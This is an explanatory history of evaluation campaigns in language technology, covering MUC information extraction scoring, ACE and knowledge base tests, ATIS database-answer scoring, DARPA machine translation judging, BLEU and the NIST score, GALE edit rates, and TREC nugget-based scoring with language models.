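Ian Soboroff of NIST opposes fully automatic judging but has been open to combining models with people. He also co-wrote the 2024 study, which presents its results partly as an answer to his objections. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) describes a wider disagreement among researchers, some of whom find models as accurate as human judges while others say models should not fully replace people in creating the answer key.

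Supporters can point out that people also disagree about individual documents, and that system rankings changed little when Voorhees, and separately Parry and colleagues, replaced the original assessors' judgments with other people's. Low agreement on single passages, as in 2025, is therefore not enough to rule models out. The opponents' best reply is that human quirks differ between assessors and tend to cancel out, whereas a single model repeats its quirks on every topic. Using several unrelated models would help, but only if they don't share the same quirks.

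The 2024 comparison doesn't settle whether a model used as a judge favours systems built on that same model, because the rankings across 77 runs could be similar even if a few runs had an unfair advantage. A more direct test would check whether replacing human judgments with the model's raises those systems' scores much more than other systems' scores. If it did, the organisers would know that the judge was biased.

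How organisers divide the work between assessors and the model also matters. In both mixed methods of 2024, the assessors never saw passages that the model had graded 0, so they could not correct the grade if one was relevant. *LLMs as Assessors* describes another goal, in which people judge only the passages that the model grades with low confidence. That would save a lot of reading, but it would not catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Assessors would also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence passages, including those graded 0.

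## Message understanding tests: scoring facts extracted from text

The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) tested programs designed to pick out who did what, where and when in a text and enter the answers in a database. This was meant to spare users some of the reading that a search system leaves to them. To score the programs, evaluators had to decide which facts each text contained and how closely a program's answers had to match them.

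### Filling in a form

The Naval Ocean Systems Center started the Message Understanding Conferences to encourage research on reading military messages automatically. Grishman (2025) recalls in *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* that for the first conference, in 1987, the teams worked from ten Navy messages of a few sentences each. Every team proposed its own output format, so nobody could score the systems against one another.

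By MUC-2 in 1989, the organisers had settled on *template filling*. They described a class of events, and a system had to fill in a form, called a template, for each such event in a text. Its fields, or *slots*, were for details such as the type of event, who carried it out, and the time and place. The MUC-2 template had ten slots and covered naval sightings and engagements. Teams could not change their systems after receiving the test messages, and only teams that took the test could attend the conference.

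Grishman and Sundheim, in *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, reprint an example from MUC-3, which covered terrorism in Latin America. A Colombian television report from April 1990 described how three heavily armed men forced a Liberal senator, Federico Estrada Vélez, out of his car at a traffic light in Medellín. Hours later a group called the Extraditables telephoned the police and the media to claim responsibility. The main slots in the answer key were:

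| Slot | Answer |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 April 1990 |
| Type of incident | Kidnapping |
| Category | Terrorist act |
| Perpetrators (people) | "Three heavily armed men" |
| Perpetrators (organisation) | "The Extraditables" |
| Confidence about the perpetrators | Claimed or admitted |
| Human target | "Federico Estrada Velez" ("Liberal senator") |
| Number of human targets | 1 |
| Type of human target | Government official |
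| Location | Colombia: Medellín (city) |
| Physical target | Not applicable |
| Effect on human target | Blank |

This is easy for a person but was hard for a program. The report has a Bogotá dateline, but the kidnapping happened in Medellín, and the text never names Colombia. It also calls the victim both a senator and a regional party leader, so a system that took these for two people would miscount the targets.

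### Matching and marking the slots

Before marking any slots, the scorer has to decide which of a system's events goes with which event in the key. An article might describe two attacks while the system reports three. Chinchor and Sundheim (1993), in *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, explain that software did this matching automatically and then compared the slots of each matched pair. It asked a person to decide only in certain cases. Each slot could have one of these results:

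| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | The system's answer matches the key |
| Partial | The answer is a near match and earns half a mark |
| Incorrect | The system and the key give different answers |
| Missing | The key has an answer but the system left the slot blank |
| Spurious | The system gave an answer but the key is blank |

The scorer then calculates precision and recall for slots instead of documents:

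- recall = (correct + ½ partial) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing)
- precision = (correct + ½ partial) / (correct + partial + incorrect + spurious)

Suppose the key has 10 filled slots, and a system fills 8 and gets 6 of them right. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

Sponsors and researchers wanted one number for ranking systems, so MUC-4 adopted the *F-measure* from research on search. With precision P and recall R, it is:

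F = 2PR / (P + R) = (2 × 0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The ordinary average of precision and recall would be slightly higher, at 0.675. The difference grows when precision and recall are far apart. A system with 20% recall and 80% precision has the same ordinary average as one with 50% for both, but its F-measure is 32% rather than 50%. Developers therefore could not get a good score by maximising one and neglecting the other.

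A sponsor who cares more about one of them can use the general formula:

F = (β² + 1)PR / (β²P + R)

Setting β to 2 treats recall as twice as important as precision and lowers the example score to 0.63. Setting it to 0.5 favours precision and raises the score to 0.71.

Scoring ignored slots that were blank in both the answer key and the system's output. Otherwise, a system that filled in almost nothing would have earned marks for all the blanks in the key. Chinchor and Sundheim calculated that counting these shared blanks as correct would have changed the rank of all 17 systems on one of the two MUC-4 test sets.

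Different kinds of mistake can produce the same F-measure. In the example above, if the system's two wrong answers are in slots that the key fills differently, the system makes four mistakes: two incorrect slots and two missing ones. If they are in slots that should be blank, it makes six: four missing slots and two spurious ones. The F-measure is 0.67 in both cases.

For MUC-5 the organisers therefore switched the official measure to *error per response fill*. It divides the number of mistakes, counting a partial answer as half a mistake, by the total number of slots with any of the five results. This gives 4/10, or 40%, in the first case and 6/12, or 50%, in the second. The MUC-5 systems ranked in the same order under the new measure as under the F-measure, but four more pairs of systems differed significantly. The new measure was more useful for showing developers what to fix than for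 ranking systems.

### Longer forms, similar scores

The forms grew quickly in the early 1990s:

| Round | Subject | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| MUC-2 (1989) | Naval sightings and engagements | 10 |
| MUC-3 (1991) | Terrorism in Central and South America | 18 |
| MUC-4 (1992) | The same | 24 |
| MUC-5 (1993) | Joint ventures and microelectronics, in English and Japanese | 47 for joint ventures |
| MUC-6 (1995) | Changes of company managers | 5 about the event, plus standard ones for people and organisations |

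MUC-5 also replaced the single form with a set of linked records. Using one form per event had made it awkward to record several facts about each of several victims. In the new format, an event could point to a separate record for each participant.

The joint ventures task needed 11 types of record, and its instructions ran to more than 40 pages. In one article, Bridgestone Sports owned 75% of a new golf club factory in Taiwan, a second company owned 15% and a third owned the remainder. The system had to work out that the remainder was 10% and find the product's two-digit code in a standard list of industries.

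Sundheim, in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, lists the highest F-measures from MUC-5:

| Subject | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 52.75 | 60.07 |
| Microelectronics | 49.18 | 56.31 |

The best score at MUC-6 was 56.40. Most MUC-6 systems had 40% to 50% recall and 60% to 70% precision, which Grishman and Sundheim call comparable to the best results of earlier rounds. Research may still have advanced, since the forms became much longer up to MUC-5, and MUC-6 gave teams far less time. But nobody had a good way to measure how much harder one task was than another. The series had no equivalent of Cornell's experiment at TREC, in which the group ran versions of its search software from eight years on the same collections.

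### Why MUC-6 split the task

Most teams spent about six months preparing for MUC-5, and DARPA's contractors spent longer. Much of that work was useful only for joint ventures or microelectronics. Few customers could afford to pay developers for half a year every time they wanted to extract a new kind of fact. The organisers also worried that systems were relying on patterns of nearby words and that too little research was going into deeper understanding.

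In December 1993 DARPA called a meeting to redesign the test. The committee wanted components that people could use immediately, systems that developers could adapt quickly to new subjects, and some measure of deeper understanding. It ended up with four tasks, and teams could choose which to enter:

- *Named entities*: mark the names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, times, percentages and amounts of money.
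- *Coreference*: link phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "Coca-Cola", "Coke" and "it".
- *Template elements*: make one record for each person or organisation, with details such as other names, location and a short description.
- *Scenario templates*: fill in a form about a particular kind of event, as in earlier rounds, but with a simpler form and only about a month to prepare.

The committee had also wanted to test whether systems could identify the meaning of each word and the grammatical structure of each sentence. It dropped both ideas after volunteers tried marking up a newspaper article by hand. The volunteers struggled to apply the dictionary's fine distinctions between word senses consistently, and almost every complicated sentence raised new questions about structure. The committee kept coreference, though it was also hard to define. Grishman and Sundheim admit that, as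 experienced linguists, they "probably should have known better" than to expect otherwise.

ISI's *What is information extraction* says the task was split to attract smaller teams, which no longer had to build a whole system. Of the 16 organisations at MUC-6, 15 entered the named entity task but only nine the scenario task.

The test articles came from the *Wall Street Journal* of 1993 and 1994, and teams promised not to look at articles from that period once they knew the scenario. The table compares the best systems' scores with the agreement between two human annotators. The F-measures in the coreference row and for the template element system were calculated from published precision and recall.

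| Task | Best system | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 96.42 | 96.68 |
| Coreference | about 65 | about 81 |
| Template elements | about 80 | 93.14 |
| Scenario templates | 56.40 | about 83 |

### Names

The named entity results surprised the organisers. Half of the 20 systems had an F-measure above 90, and the best, from the company SRA, almost equalled the agreement between the annotators. Sundheim concluded that finding common types of names was largely a solved problem.

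The comparison with human performance was a little generous, because the human figure came from scoring one annotator's first draft against the other's and so included both people's mistakes. One careful annotator would probably have scored higher against the final answer key. The test also had only 30 articles, all from one newspaper and many of them about business.

The difference between capital and lowercase letters also helped. When SRA ran its system on a version of the test entirely in capitals, recall fell from 96% to 85% and precision from 97% to 89%. All the texts in the first four conferences had been in capitals, so the older systems had worked without this help.

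Company names were harder to recognise than people's names, partly because many companies are named after people. In the template element task, six of the eleven main systems recorded the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson as a person. In the named entity task, systems commonly mistook "60 pounds" for money in a sentence about an executive who had lost weight.

### Links and descriptions

Coreference needed a different way of counting because the answer is a set of groups. If four phrases refer to one company, three links are enough to join them. A system that makes two separate pairs has two of the three links, so its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 100%. If the answer key has two separate pairs and the system joins all four phrases, its recall is 100% and its precision is 2/3.

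Systems linked names and pronouns fairly well but had trouble with ordinary descriptions. Several teams estimated that matching different forms of a name would by itself give about 30% recall at 90% precision. Descriptions also lowered scores for template elements, where the best system had 75% recall and 86% precision overall but only 38% and 51% for descriptions of organisations. This was partly due to strict marking, because a description had to match the key exactly to earn any credit.

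### Why events were so much harder

The best score for events was 40 points lower than the best score for names. One possible reason is that the event task was less clear, even to people. The two annotators agreed about 14 points less on events than on names, which could account for roughly a third of the gap. But the best system was about 27 points below the annotators on events, while on names it was almost level with them.

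Teams also had only about four weeks to prepare for the scenario task. Grishman's group at New York University, which got the highest score, first had to replace its slow grammatical analysis with faster pattern matching. Its recall on the training articles rose from 29% to 48% in a week and ended at 54%, while its recall on the test was 47%. With more time, the group would probably have found more events. But the MUC-5 teams had six months or longer, and their best F-measures were between 49 and 60, though their forms were more complicated to fill in.

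For some of the more obscure slots, systems had to work out why a post was vacant, whether the new manager had already started and how the manager's old and new employers were related. The lowest error rate on the last of these was 72%. Sundheim describes a proposal to drop such slots. Dropping them would have raised the scores, but systems also did badly on simple slots. On one that recorded only whether a person was taking up a post or leaving it, the lowest error rate was still 47%. A choice between two answers should not be that hard, so many of those errors probably came from events that systems had missed or invented.

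A MUC-5 score report with the same F-measure as the best English joint ventures system, 52.75, supports this explanation. When Chinchor and Sundheim leave out the slots in records that the system missed or invented, recall rises from 57% to 75%, precision from 49% to about 70%, and the F-measure to about 73. So about 20 points of the F-measure loss came from getting whole records wrong. The system identified relevant articles with 96% recall and 92% precision, but it often failed to put together the right set of companies, activities and relationships from each article.

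Varied wording made events hard to find. One MUC-6 article said that Peter Kim "was hired from WPP Group's J. Walter Thompson" to be vice chairman, and a reader could tell from the rest of the article that the new employer was McCann-Erickson. Only two systems produced anything recognisable as this event, and the better attempt wrongly recorded Kim as vice chairman of WPP Group. Many systems did not treat "hired" as a sign of a management change.

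Errors also accumulate. If recording an event correctly takes four decisions, and a system gets each one right 87% of the time, it will get all four right only 57% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Improving just one decision would have a limited effect, because none is particularly weak.

The scenario results also did little to separate the competitors. Sundheim reports that differences of up to 15 points might not change the ranking, and most of the higher-scoring systems were statistically tied. Grishman suggests that New York University may have come first because its team "stayed up late a few more nights" than the others.

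MUC-7, which ended the series in 1998, added a fifth task, extracting relations such as a person working for a company. *Information Extraction, Automatic* (Cunningham, 2004) gives typical good scores of about 75% for relations and about 60% for events. Cunningham concludes from the series that developers can extract simple facts from many kinds of text, but need to restrict the subject to extract complicated ones.

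### ACE and the knowledge base tests

Automatic Content Extraction (ACE), the successor to MUC, began in 1999 and held tests roughly every year from 2000 to 2008. MUC had chosen one narrow subject at a time, whereas ACE tried to cover the news in general. Its 2005 event task had 33 types of event, including marriages, attacks, arrests and bankruptcies. Later rounds also used Chinese and Arabic texts. Grishman credits larger and better datasets from the Linguistic Data Consortium with improving the results.

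ACE also changed the scoring, using a value score that weighted some items more than others and subtracted points for invented ones. A perfect system scored 100%, a system with no output scored zero, and one with too many invented items could score below zero.

A simplified example shows how the weights affect a ranking. Suppose each person is worth 1 point, each organisation 0.5 and each place 0.25, and a text contains four of each. The total is 7 points. Neither system below invents anything:

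| System | Share of items found | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Finds only the people | 4/12 = 33% | 4/7 = 57% |
| Finds only the organisations and places | 8/12 = 67% | 3/7 = 43% |

The system that finds fewer items wins because the sponsor has decided that people matter more. The detection cost in NIST's speaker tests similarly reflects the sponsor's priorities. But a value score is harder to interpret than precision or recall, because a score of 57% is not a percentage of items that a reader could count. In *25 years of information extraction*, a commentary on a review by Grishman, Reiter (2020) notes that researchers dislike complex measures such as ACE's.

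ACE scored almost everything one document at a time. From 2009, a series called Knowledge Base Population, part of NIST's Text Analysis Conference, tested whether systems could combine facts from many documents. Its early rounds had two main tasks. In *entity linking*, a system had to decide which database entry a name referred to (which Jack Smith, for example), or report that there was no such entry. In *slot filling*, the system searched a large collection for facts about a given person or organisation.

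This was closer to what an analyst needs, because one correct answer was enough even if 50 articles repeated the fact. But as in text search, recall was hard to measure in a collection too large for annotators to read in full.

### Language models and old answer keys

Reiter reports that by 2019 extraction had improved less than speech recognition or translation. Grishman wrote in 2025 that large language models had since changed the field in promising ways. MUC ended in 1998 and ACE in 2008, so neither has official scores for the language models of 2025 and 2026, and the old ceiling of about 60% on events does not show what these models can do. MUC-6 teams spent weeks writing patterns for words like "hired", while a developer can now describe the slots to a model in ordinary language.

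Researchers can still run new models on the old data, but the results need careful interpretation. According to ISI, people were still using ACE's 2005 collection nearly 20 years later, so models may have been tuned to it or trained on its test data. Strict matching can also mark a correct description of an organisation as wrong because its wording differs from the answer key.

Disagreement between annotators limits what the old MUC answer keys can measure. Two annotators agreed on only about 83% of the MUC-6 event task, so a model that scored 85% might be as good as a careful person or better, and evaluators could not tell which from the key. To find out, they would need new articles, several annotators for each one, and a way to record more than one acceptable answer. The MUC keys already allowed alternatives for some slots, but each had to be listed in advance.

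## Scoring answers when many are right: spoken queries, translation and generated text

The Message Understanding Conferences listed alternative answers in the answer key. This works for a company with two names, but nobody could list every good translation of a newspaper article or every good reply to a request for a report. Organisers instead scored something narrower than the text itself, such as the database rows behind an answer or the short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one. This made large tests affordable, but the scores missed some mistakes that any reader would notice.

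### Scoring the database answer

For the air-travel (ATIS) tests, DARPA's researchers could not agree on a standard way to represent a question's meaning, and the systems' internal representations were too different to compare. But every system had to look up its answers in the same database, so the scorers assumed that a system had understood the question if it retrieved the right flights.

The method came from the company BBN. *A Proposal for SLS Evaluation*, by Boisen, Ramshaw and colleagues there, set out a Common Answer Specification. An answer was a table, written as a list of rows in parentheses. In the paper's example of a staff database, two employees would be written as `((2341 "SMITH") (5573 "JONES"))`. The specification also set the minimum an answer had to contain. A system asked for every employee's phone number had to return the numbers and could add the names.

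Because systems could add columns and put them in any order, a program called the comparator had to work out which columns to check. Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, describe the steps:

1. Choose columns in the system's answer that might match those in the reference answer.
2. Ignore the other columns, and delete any duplicate rows that this creates.
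3. Check whether the remaining rows are the same as the reference rows, in any order.
4. If they are not, try another choice of columns until one matches or none are left.

The designers knew that developers could exploit this. A system could get every yes-or-no question right by returning both "true" and "false", because the comparator would use whichever column matched. In the air-travel tests, one long row about an American Airlines flight could answer a question about its departure time, its meals or the earliest flight to Chicago. The organisers therefore added a maximum answer. For a question about an arrival time, a system had to return the flight and the time and could add the airline's name, but got no credit if it included meals or fares.

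People also had to agree on what the questions meant, which Boisen and Bates call one of the hardest parts. If someone asked for direct flights from Boston to Dallas that serve meals, for example, they had to decide whether a flight that stops in Chicago counts as direct and whether a snack is a meal. The organisers settled about 60 such points in a document called the Principles of Interpretation. By 1993 it was about ten pages long and drew on some 10,000 recorded queries, according to Hirschman, Bates and colleagues in *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (1993).

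### What the air-travel tests left out

The original proposal excluded questions that were ambiguous or very vague, needed sorted results, asked for missing data or rested on a false assumption. In the air-travel tests, annotators put each query in class A if it made sense alone, class D if it depended on an earlier query, or class X if nobody could define a correct database answer for it.

The first test, in 1990, scored only class A queries. Later tests added class D, but in November 1992 the scorers still had to leave out 328 of the 1,002 queries. The share left out ranged from 17% of the queries recorded at MIT to 56% of those recorded at AT&T. Systems received all the queries in their original order, with no indication of which ones would be scored.

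By December 1993 the unscored share had fallen to 20%. The lowest error rates on spoken queries moved in different directions:

| Queries | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 10.2% | 8.9% |
| Class D | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Both | 11.0% | 13.2% |

Pallett and colleagues suggest that the growing list of interpretations had allowed some queries to be scored for the first time, and that these queries were harder. If so, part of the overall increase came from a more complete test rather than worse systems.

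A system could also return the correct table after misunderstanding the query. If it recognized "Tuesday" as "Wednesday" and all the flights ran daily, the comparator would mark the answer correct, even though a user who noticed the wrong day would have good reason to reject it. Useful but incomplete answers got no credit.

The most serious omission was conversation. Travel agents ask questions, but in these tests any system that replied with a question was automatically marked wrong. The annotators also put a user's reply in class X if it made sense only as an answer to the system's question. Patti Price of SRI had warned about this before the first test. Pallett's *Data Collection And Evaluation* reports that Price's group recorded more than 12 hours of people planning air travel with one another and found that they rarely said anything like a database query. A caller would say they needed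 a reservation and then give the details bit by bit.

In October 1992 the organisers tried a test with live users. Five systems took part, and each site had eight people work on four travel problems. Human evaluators read the logs and could mark an answer as partially correct and judge whether a system's questions were appropriate. Any two evaluators agreed about 90% of the time, and each problem took only 5 to 15 minutes to review.

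Developers found the logs useful for locating faults, but the trial couldn't rank the systems because each site had recruited its own users, and some users did not follow the instructions. A system's first reply also changes what a live user says next, so the systems don't all get identical input as they do with recordings. A fair comparison with live users therefore needs many more people and much tighter control.

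DARPA dropped the double penalty for wrong answers in 1993. In an experiment that Hirschman and colleagues mention, users of one system noticed its errors before their next query 90% of the time. On that evidence, a wrong answer from that system should have been penalized only 1.25 times as much as no answer.

### Human judges of translation

Translations can't be checked against a database, so DARPA began by asking people to judge them. In 1991 it started funding three research systems. IBM's Candide used statistics to translate French, and Pangloss, from three universities, used knowledge-based methods to translate Spanish. Dragon Systems' Lingstat combined both kinds of method to translate Japanese. White (1992) explains in *The DARPA Methodology* that sponsors wanted to compare the three approaches even though each system translated a different language.

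In the 1992 comprehension test, professionals translated *Wall Street Journal* articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and the systems translated them back into English. Readers who knew none of the three languages then answered multiple-choice questions about the output. But when a reader answered wrongly, nobody could tell whether the system or the professional had lost the information. Even readers who saw the original English made 13 mistakes, about one per article.

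DARPA also had panels of professional translators grade the output on a US government scale for human translators. The organisers found it very hard to recruit enough experts willing to give up a week or more, and the panels struggled to agree. The systems made so many unusual mistakes that the organisers had to alter the scale, which defeated the purpose of borrowing an established one.

For the 1993 tests, which White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993) introduce in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, DARPA switched to measures that any literate English speaker could apply:

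- *Adequacy*: the evaluator compares a professional translation, divided into short fragments, with the system's output and rates from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning is there.
- *Fluency*: the evaluator sees only the output and rates from 1 to 5 how much each sentence reads like good English.

The organisers kept the comprehension test but dropped the back-translation. *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation* (White, 1995) describes the later version, called informativeness, which had six questions per article and six possible answers to each, including "cannot be determined".

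All three measures were scored from 0 to 1, but they did not always rank systems in the same order. In January 1994 Lingstat came last among the Japanese systems on adequacy, at 0.147, and on fluency, at 0.114, but first on comprehension, at 0.509, against 0.386 for the commercial system Systran. Readers could apparently answer questions from very bad English, so the same system could rank last or first depending on which measure a sponsor chose.

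### The cost of asking people

Thirty people each spent a day on the January 1994 evaluation and made about 769 judgments, or 23,060 altogether (White, O'Connell and O'Mara 1994, *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*). Statistical analysis showed that the scores depended on the evaluator, the article and the article's position in the booklet. The next round therefore used 100 articles per language instead of 20, and the number of judgments for each system rose from about 1,070 to 5,360.

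The organisers also had to correct for changes in the evaluators. Fluency scores seemed to have fallen in the second 1994 round, but so had the scores for some of January's translations, which the evaluators had rated again without knowing it. White concludes that the new evaluators were harsher and that the systems had improved. The larger test did not reduce the variation between articles for individual systems, and White suggests that 20 articles per language might have been enough after all.

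White and Taylor (1998), in *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation*, call this method costly and propose instead to find out which jobs a translation is good enough for. Someone throwing out irrelevant documents can probably work with much worse English than someone extracting names and dates, who in turn needs less polish than a publisher. An agency could have used the results to decide what to do with a system, but developers had a more immediate problem, because they changed their software constantly and could not convene a panel each time.

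### BLEU

In July 2001 researchers from IBM presented an automatic measure called BLEU at a DARPA meeting. BLEU counts the *n-grams*, or sequences of *n* words, that a system's output shares with one or more human translations, normally using sequences of one to four words. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, explains that single-word matches are meant to reflect adequacy and longer matches fluency.

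For each length, the scorer divides the number of matching n-grams by the total number in the output. It *clips* the matches, so a sequence earns credit at most as many times as it appears in a reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, clipping lowers the single-word score of the output "the the the the" from 4/4 to 2/4.

These fractions are precisions, so a system could still do well by outputting only the few words it was sure of. Recall is hard to define with several references, so BLEU has a *brevity penalty* instead:

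BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise, BP is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output.

Suppose the reference is "the minister will not attend the meeting on Friday". System A's output is "the minister will not go to the meeting Friday", and system B's is "the minister will attend the meeting on Friday":

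| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7/9 | 8/8 |
| Pairs | 4/8 | 6/7 |
| Three words | 2/7 | 4/6 |
| Four words | 1/6 | 2/5 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.88 |
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.61 |

System A conveys the reference's meaning in different words. System B omits one short word from the reference, which reverses the meaning, but it scores much higher because the rest of its wording matches.

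This is an unfairly small test. BLEU adds up the matches over hundreds of sentences, and a second reference might well contain "go to the meeting". Over a whole test, a system that matches more of the references usually is better. Papineni reports correlations with human judgments of 0.99 for Chinese and 0.98 for Arabic. The expensive human judgments from DARPA's 1994 tests were also used to check BLEU as a cheaper replacement, and the correlations for the French and Spanish systems were between 0.94 and 0.99.

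### The NIST score and the open translation tests

DARPA commissioned NIST to build a scoring tool based on IBM's work. Doddington (2002), in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics*, explains how the NIST version differs. BLEU multiplies its four precisions, so a few chance matches of long sequences can move the score a lot. NIST adds up the contributions instead, and gives more credit for rarer sequences:

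weight = log₂(occurrences of the sequence without its last word / occurrences of the full sequence)

NIST counts these occurrences in the reference translations. If "prime" appears eight times and "minister" always follows it, the pair "prime minister" has a weight of log₂(8/8), or 0, because the second word adds no information. If "the" appears 64 times and "the treaty" twice, the pair has a weight of log₂(64/2), or 5. This weighting also makes it harder to raise a score by adding common phrases to the output.

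NIST also reduced the penalty for short output. An output 10% shorter than the reference loses about 10% of its score under BLEU and about 5% under NIST's formula.

The NIST score matched human judgments of adequacy better than BLEU did on all four sets of translations Doddington examined, but matched judgments of fluency better only on the Chinese set. The Chinese comparison covered six commercial systems, and a high correlation is easier to get when a few systems differ widely in quality. The automatic scores agreed much less with the judges' ratings of professional translators, whose work differs in subtler ways.

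Doddington also found that human adequacy scores for the same systems agreed less between news sources than human and automatic scores did on a single source. Anyone choosing a translation system would therefore have learned more from testing it on the kind of text it would translate than from replacing the automatic score with human judges.

NIST's 2002 test covered translation from Chinese and Arabic into English, and the translations were scored both by people and automatically, using n-grams. In its plan for the test, NIST (2002) said that later tests might use only automatic scoring if it proved adequate. From 2006 NIST ran the series as OpenMT, which was open to anyone working on translation.

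### When BLEU got the ranking wrong

In the 2005 test, human judges ranked one of the seven Arabic entries first, but BLEU, an automatic measure, ranked it sixth. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn examined why in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006).

English speakers who didn't know Arabic had produced the entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then tidying up the result. In one sentence they wrote that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference, while the reference translation had "would boycott". The judges gave their sentence 4s and 5s. The system BLEU ranked second matched a similar number of n-grams, but the judges gave its version 2s and 3s because it left out the boycott.

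BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in the adequacy scores with this entry included, and 87% without it. The other six entries were statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and most of their developers had tuned them for high BLEU scores. Callison-Burch had written the description of the unusual entry and so had an interest in its reputation, but the judgments came from NIST's evaluation.

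Callison-Burch and colleagues also compared Systran, which used hand-written translation rules, with statistical systems on French. BLEU again greatly underestimated the system that worked differently. They suggest that BLEU may be valid only for comparing similar systems. That would be a serious limit for a funding agency, which needs to know whether an unfamiliar approach is better than the usual one.

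They also show how little BLEU restricts word order. It gives no credit for a pair of adjacent words that doesn't appear in a reference, so one can cut the sentence between those words and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. One 18-word output from the 2005 test, counting punctuation marks as words, had ten matching pairs. This left eight pieces, which can be arranged in 8!, or 40,320, orders. Translation systems don't normally shuffle sentences at random, but the calculation shows that very different sentences can get the same score.

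### Counting a person's corrections

GALE, a large DARPA programme that began in 2005, used a measure closer to what a translation costs its user. An editor who had a correct human translation changed the system's output as little as possible, until it was readable and had the same meaning. Software then counted the changes:

edit rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moved phrases) / words in the reference

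This resembles the word error rate, except that moving a whole phrase counts as one edit and the editor's version keeps any acceptable wording from the output. In the example above, the editor could leave system A's sentence alone, for an edit rate of zero. System B's sentence needs the word "not", for a rate of 1/9, or 11%, so the better translation now gets the better score.

But a sentence with "attend meeting" instead of "attend the meeting" would also get 11%. Like the word error rate, the measure gives the same weight to a missing "the" as to a missing "not".

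DARPA set targets for each phase of GALE, and teams that missed them could lose their funding. Editors could affect that outcome, because one who also polished the style would add edits and worsen a system's score. The Linguistic Data Consortium (2014) later wrote detailed rules for editors in BOLT, another DARPA programme, with a section on capturing the meaning of the reference. Editing was also too slow for everyday development, since every new version of a system produced new sentences to correct. Developers still needed an automatic score such as BLEU between official tests.

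Researchers kept using BLEU long after its faults were known. The blog post *12 Critical Flaws of BLEU* cites an award-winning 2020 paper by Mathur and colleagues that called for retiring BLEU as the standard measure. Many developers now use neural models, such as COMET, that are trained on past human ratings to predict how people would score a translation. These models can score "boycott" and "not attend" as similar in meaning, but developers can tune a system to them as they did to BLEU.

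In 2025, the official rankings at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main yearly evaluation, were still based on human judgments. For most of the language pairs they judged, professional annotators marked the errors in each translation as minor or major and then gave it an overall score. For two pairs, they instead classified every error by type and severity. Annotators can therefore penalize a missing "not" much more than a missing "the", which neither BLEU nor GALE's edit rate could ensure.

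### Counting facts in an answer

TREC's question answering track began with questions that had short answers, such as a date or a name. In 2003 it added questions such as "What is a golden parachute?", which take several sentences to answer. An assessor read what the systems returned, did some research and listed the separate facts that a good answer might contain, which TREC called *nuggets*. The assessor marked each nugget *vital* if an answer would be incomplete without it and *okay* otherwise, then checked which nuggets each answer contained, whatever its wording.

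Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer included. Precision was harder, because nobody could say how many separate facts a paragraph contained in total. TREC used length as a substitute. Each vital or okay nugget earned an allowance of 100 characters, and an answer lost precision only if it went over its total allowance:

precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

Suppose the assessor lists five vital nuggets, and a 600-character answer contains three of them and one okay nugget. Its recall is 3/5, or 0.60. Its allowance is 400 characters, so its precision is 1 − 200/600, or 0.67. After the first year, TREC combined the two using the F-measure with β set to 3, which strongly favours recall. This answer would score 0.61. Padding it to 1,200 characters would halve its precision but lower its score only to 0.56.

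An okay nugget earned no credit but let the system give a longer answer without penalty. A single judgment about whether a fact was vital could change the score a lot, particularly when the list was short. If the assessor had marked one of the two missing facts as okay rather than vital, recall would have risen from 3/5 to 3/4.

Organisers can reuse the list of nuggets, but somebody still has to look for each nugget in every new answer.

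### Language models that count facts

The organisers of TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track automated this work in 2024 with a program called AutoNuggetizer. It uses a language model in three steps:

1. The model reads passages judged relevant to the request and builds up a list of nuggets.
2. It labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps at most 20.
3. It reads each system's answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

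The strictest score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. In one of the track's tasks, TREC gave every team the same retrieved passages, so differences in this score came from how systems selected and wrote up the facts. In another, teams did their own searching, so a system could miss a nugget either because it never found the fact or because it left it out.

The organisers first compared the automatic scores with mostly human scoring on 21 topics and 45 runs. The two methods ranked whole runs similarly, but their rankings of systems on individual topics matched much less closely, so a developer could not rely on the automatic score to find out why an answer had failed.

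There is reason for caution even about the rankings, because BLEU also agreed well with people until someone entered a system that worked differently. Nearly all the systems in the 2024 track used language models to write their answers, so the comparison provided little evidence of how the program would score an answer written by a person. Systems built on the scorer's own model may also have an advantage, as with relevance judgments by language models, here because they tend to overlook the same facts as the scorer.

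Scores agreed more closely with human scoring when the organisers automated only one part, for instance by having people edit the list of nuggets and leaving the matching to the model. This uses the assessors' time well, because the organisers can reuse a checked list to score every later answer to the same request.

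## What the campaigns achieved and what they cost research

Sponsors paid for the evaluations because they expected them to speed up research. Language technology improved greatly while the campaigns ran, but computers also became much faster and researchers got far more data. We can't know how much progress there would have been without the tests, so the case for the campaigns depends on how they could have caused progress and whether there are signs that they did.

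### How testing might speed up research

According to AI Magazine, Liberman and Wayne trace breakthroughs in transcription, translation and text analysis to ten DARPA programmes over 40 years, and argue that DARPA's method was a major cause. They credit ambitious numerical targets, steady funding and common tasks, along with larger datasets and faster computers. Both men worked in these programmes, so they are not neutral.

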